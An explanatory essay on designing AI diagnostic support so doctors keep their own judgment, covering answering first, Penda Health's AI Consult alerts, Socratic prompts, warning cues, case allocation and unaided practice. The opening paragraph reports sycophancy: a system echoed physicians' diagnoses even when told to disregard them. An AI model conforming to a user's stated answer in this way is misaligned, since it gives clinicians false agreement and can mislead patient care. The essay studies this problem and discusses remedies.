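Another possible reason is that the system adapted its answers to the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the system had, even though it had been instructed to disregard what the physician had written. If a doctor enters a diagnosis of gastroenteritis and the system returns the same one, the doctor may learn very little from the agreement, because the two answers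 aren't independent.

She can avoid this by entering the findings without her diagnosis and comparing the answers herself. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* recommends recording both judgments before sharing either, and asking the LLM to challenge the assumptions in the doctor's question. It presents these as ideas to test.

Writing down their own answer first doesn't reliably protect doctors from bad advice. In Everett and colleagues' second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physicians saw the system's output, but fell in 12. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, altered advice misled radiologists nearly as often when they had already given their own answer as when they saw the advice first.

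A better reason for the doctor to commit first is that she still makes the whole diagnosis herself. If she also writes down how sure she is, she builds a record she can use to check whether she is right when she feels certain. Physicians who answered first took only about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among those who followed the instructions. Everett and colleagues did not test whether answering first made physicians better at diagnosing patients without AI.

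Some newer tools make it harder for doctors to commit to a diagnosis first, because they offer suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of overreliance in a test of one such tool, which listened to the conversation.

### Interrupting only for likely errors

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the clinicians' notes in the background as they move from one part of the record to the next. A green check mark means the tool found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge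 it before going on but can keep her decision.

The clinician forms her own judgment in every case, and the system interrupts her only when it detects a problem. Suppose she is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, and the system raises an alert for 60% of her mistakes and 5% of her correct decisions. She gets 160 alerts, of which 120 are justified, and works through the other 840 cases without interruption, but she is also wrong in 80 of those. The absence of an alert lowers the chance that she is wrong from 20% to about 10%, so she shouldn't treat it as proof that she is right.

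*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool. Physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which group each belonged to. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI Consult, or about one fewer error in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

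The tool took time to work this well. An earlier version, which gave advice only when the clinician asked, was used in about 60% of visits. After Penda made the checks automatic, clinicians at first left serious concerns unresolved nearly as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached them individually and showed them how often they ignored red alerts compared with their peers. It also had to raise the threshold for some alerts, because clinicians start to ignore a system that interrupts too often.

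In a later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as a return visit for unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or an unplanned transfer to a hospital. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool and the adjusted odds were lower, but neither result shows a clear effect. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

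Expert reviewers more often rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as appropriate. The higher ratings may not reflect better reasoning by the clinicians, because they could copy the system's suggestions into their notes.

The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the reviewers thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28%. Clinicians more often neglected good advice than accepted bad advice, so automation bias was apparently not the main problem.

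The tool can still help when it prompts a clinician to re-examine the patient. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. She heard the abnormal sound through her own stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

### Supplying objections instead of a verdict

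A system could also give the doctor reasons to reconsider her diagnosis without showing her its own. If she writes "gastroenteritis" for the young man with abdominal pain, it could prompt her to check whether the vomiting began before or after the pain, or flag that nobody has recorded whether he still has his appendix. She would then have to find the answer and decide how much it matters.

In *Computer Says*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma favor systems of this kind. They want AI systems to prompt doctors to justify their judgments, confront them with research and guidelines, and flag missing data. They call such features "Socratic", Jäger's word for authorities of this kind. They also want a system to indicate where its competence ends, for instance when a treatment decision depends on the patient's experiences and wishes.

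Everett and colleagues' results offer some indirect support for having AI criticize diagnoses. Their system criticized each diagnosis, and physicians gained more from it than physicians in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial gained from ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gain to their system's design, but their participants also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The physicians also saw the system's own diagnoses, so the trial can't show whether criticisms alone would have helped.

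A system that withholds its diagnosis may still influence the doctor. A doctor who gets three questions about the appendix can guess the diagnosis, and questions about the wrong organ may distract her. Withholding a reliable diagnosis could also harm the patient when the doctor can't judge the evidence well. A primary care doctor who can't read retinal photographs gains nothing from a list of questions about them. The arrangement suits residents better, as well as doctors who have examined the patient and have information that the system lacks.

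Starke and colleagues acknowledge that caution is useful only if it matches the evidence. A system that marks every diagnosis as uncertain doesn't help a doctor decide which ones to check.

### Warning cues, and what happens when they are wrong

A warning cue shows the doctor how much to trust each verdict. Researchers in Pakistan tested such cues after finding that errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled physicians trained in AI. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to work on six written cases with or without cues. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases.

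Physicians in the cue group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a colored light based on the average judgment of three LLMs. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the loss that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and made different comparisons.

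According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so only the first two were independent of ChatGPT, the model under review. The light was to be red when the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green when it was 100%, and orange in between.

A higher average score doesn't show what happens when the cue is wrong. A false red light may lead the doctor to reject a correct recommendation. If an incorrect one gets no red light, she may feel reassured and check it less carefully than she would if the system gave no cues at all.

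Suppose a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts and 100 are wrong. Without a cue, the doctor catches 40% of the wrong ones and overturns 3% of the correct ones. With a cue, she looks harder at verdicts with a red light, so she catches 60% of the wrong ones and overturns 6% of the correct ones. She relaxes when there is no red light, and the figures fall to 20% and 1%. If the light also turns red for a fifth of the correct verdicts, the results depend on how many of the wrong ones it detects:

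| Cue | Wrong verdicts she catches | Correct verdicts she overturns | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| Red for 70 of the 100 wrong verdicts | 48 | 18 | 70 |
| Red for 30 of the 100 wrong verdicts | 32 | 18 | 86 |

With the weaker cue, the doctor catches fewer of the system's mistakes than she would with no cue. She also overturns fewer of its correct verdicts, so overall accuracy hardly changes.

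The trial may overstate how well cues would work in a hospital. People had inserted the errors, and an LLM can probably recognize a mistake it would not have made. But different LLMs naturally make many of the same errors, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found on test questions. If ChatGPT and the raters all underestimate the likelihood of appendicitis in older patients, the light will not turn red in the cases where the doctor most needs a warning.

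### Allocating cases one by one

All these arrangements leave the doctor with some version of every case. A hospital could instead give each case either to her or to the system, which is what Agarwal and colleagues recommended for radiologists who can't combine an AI prediction with their own reading. Computer scientists call the method learning to defer. The rule is to give the case to the system if

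system's chance of being right on this case − doctor's chance of being right on it > cost of the handover

When the doctor doesn't judge a case, she misses the practice and can't give the patient her own reasons. To use the rule, the hospital has to express these and any other losses in points of accuracy.

CoDoC, a program that Google researchers introduced in 2023, estimates whether an existing AI system or a doctor is more likely to be right about a case. Using past cases in which the correct diagnosis is known, it compares how often the system and the doctors were right at each score the system gave. It then learns which scores the hospital should accept and which cases it should send to a doctor. Its developers reported that, in a simulation using past British mammograms, it reduced both false alarms and radiologists' workload without missing more cancers.

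A made-up example for appendicitis shows where the gain comes from:

| System's score for appendicitis | Patients | System right | Doctor right | Who gets the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 97% | 92% | System |
| Middle | 300 | 70% | 82% | Doctor |
| High | 200 | 96% | 90% | System |
| All | 1,000 | 88.7% | 88.6% | 92.3% right overall |

The doctor and the system are about equally accurate overall, but dividing the cases between them prevents about 36 errors. If the hospital assigns a two-point penalty to a handover, the division stays the same. If the penalty is above six points, the doctor keeps every case.

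Researchers can also train a system with this division in mind. Everett and colleagues describe how Wilder and colleagues trained a model to find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. They trained it to do best where pathologists were weakest, and to learn when to leave a case to a pathologist.

The averages in the table can be wrong about a particular patient. If the young man has a scar from an earlier appendectomy and the system gives him a high score, the rule assigns his case to the system. Lange would have the doctor reconsider when she has evidence that the system lacked, but she can't if she never sees the patient. MASAI avoided the problem because a radiologist still looked at every scan.

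Allocation also changes the doctor's work. She now judges 300 patients, nearly all of them difficult, instead of 1,000. The practice might make her better at difficult cases. Or she might lose her sense of what ordinary appendicitis looks like and fall below the 82% accuracy that justified giving her those cases. If the hospital updated its estimates, the rule would then pass more difficult cases to the system, and she would get even less practice.

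### Planned practice without the system

A hospital could also protect skill by switching the system off for some cases. This has a cost if doctors are less accurate without it. Suppose working unaided lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points and doctors handle 10% of cases that way. Overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points. The hospital gets something back when the system is down, or when nobody has validated it for the patient in question. The practice is worthwhile if

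share of cases without a usable system × accuracy preserved there > share of practice cases × accuracy lost in them

If the system is unavailable or unfit in 5% of cases, the practice is worthwhile only if it keeps accuracy in those cases at least 10 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. Even at the Polish centers, adenoma detection fell by only six points, so preventing all of that fall would not be enough.

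The case for practice is stronger if it also helps doctors notice the system's mistakes. An improvement of 0.3 points in the remaining 85% of cases would offset about half the loss, and practice would then need to preserve only about 5 points in the cases without a usable system.

But 10% may not be enough practice. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without the software, so if they did lose skill, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

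A hospital can let doctors practice diagnosing on their own without withholding the system from patients. Doctors can commit to a diagnosis before they see the system's output, or work through old cases whose outcomes are known. With old cases, the hospital can also choose difficult ones and promptly tell doctors where they went wrong. Both methods take up doctors' time, but neither has to make patients' diagnoses less accurate.

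### What hospitals do now

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinizes each AI tool before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Tanner reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," and asked which skills doctors need to retain.

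None of the trials of committing first, safety nets or warning cues tested doctors with the system off after months of use, so none shows that its arrangement preserves skill. Agweyu and colleagues call for research into which designs encourage critical reasoning and which lead doctors to leave the thinking to the system.

The closest thing to evidence comes from the earlier Penda study. Among clinicians using the tool, the share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes before the system flagged them. That may be right, but missing vital signs also triggered red alerts, so some of the fall could come from clinicians learning to fill in the record more completely, which is useful but not the same as becoming better at diagnosis.
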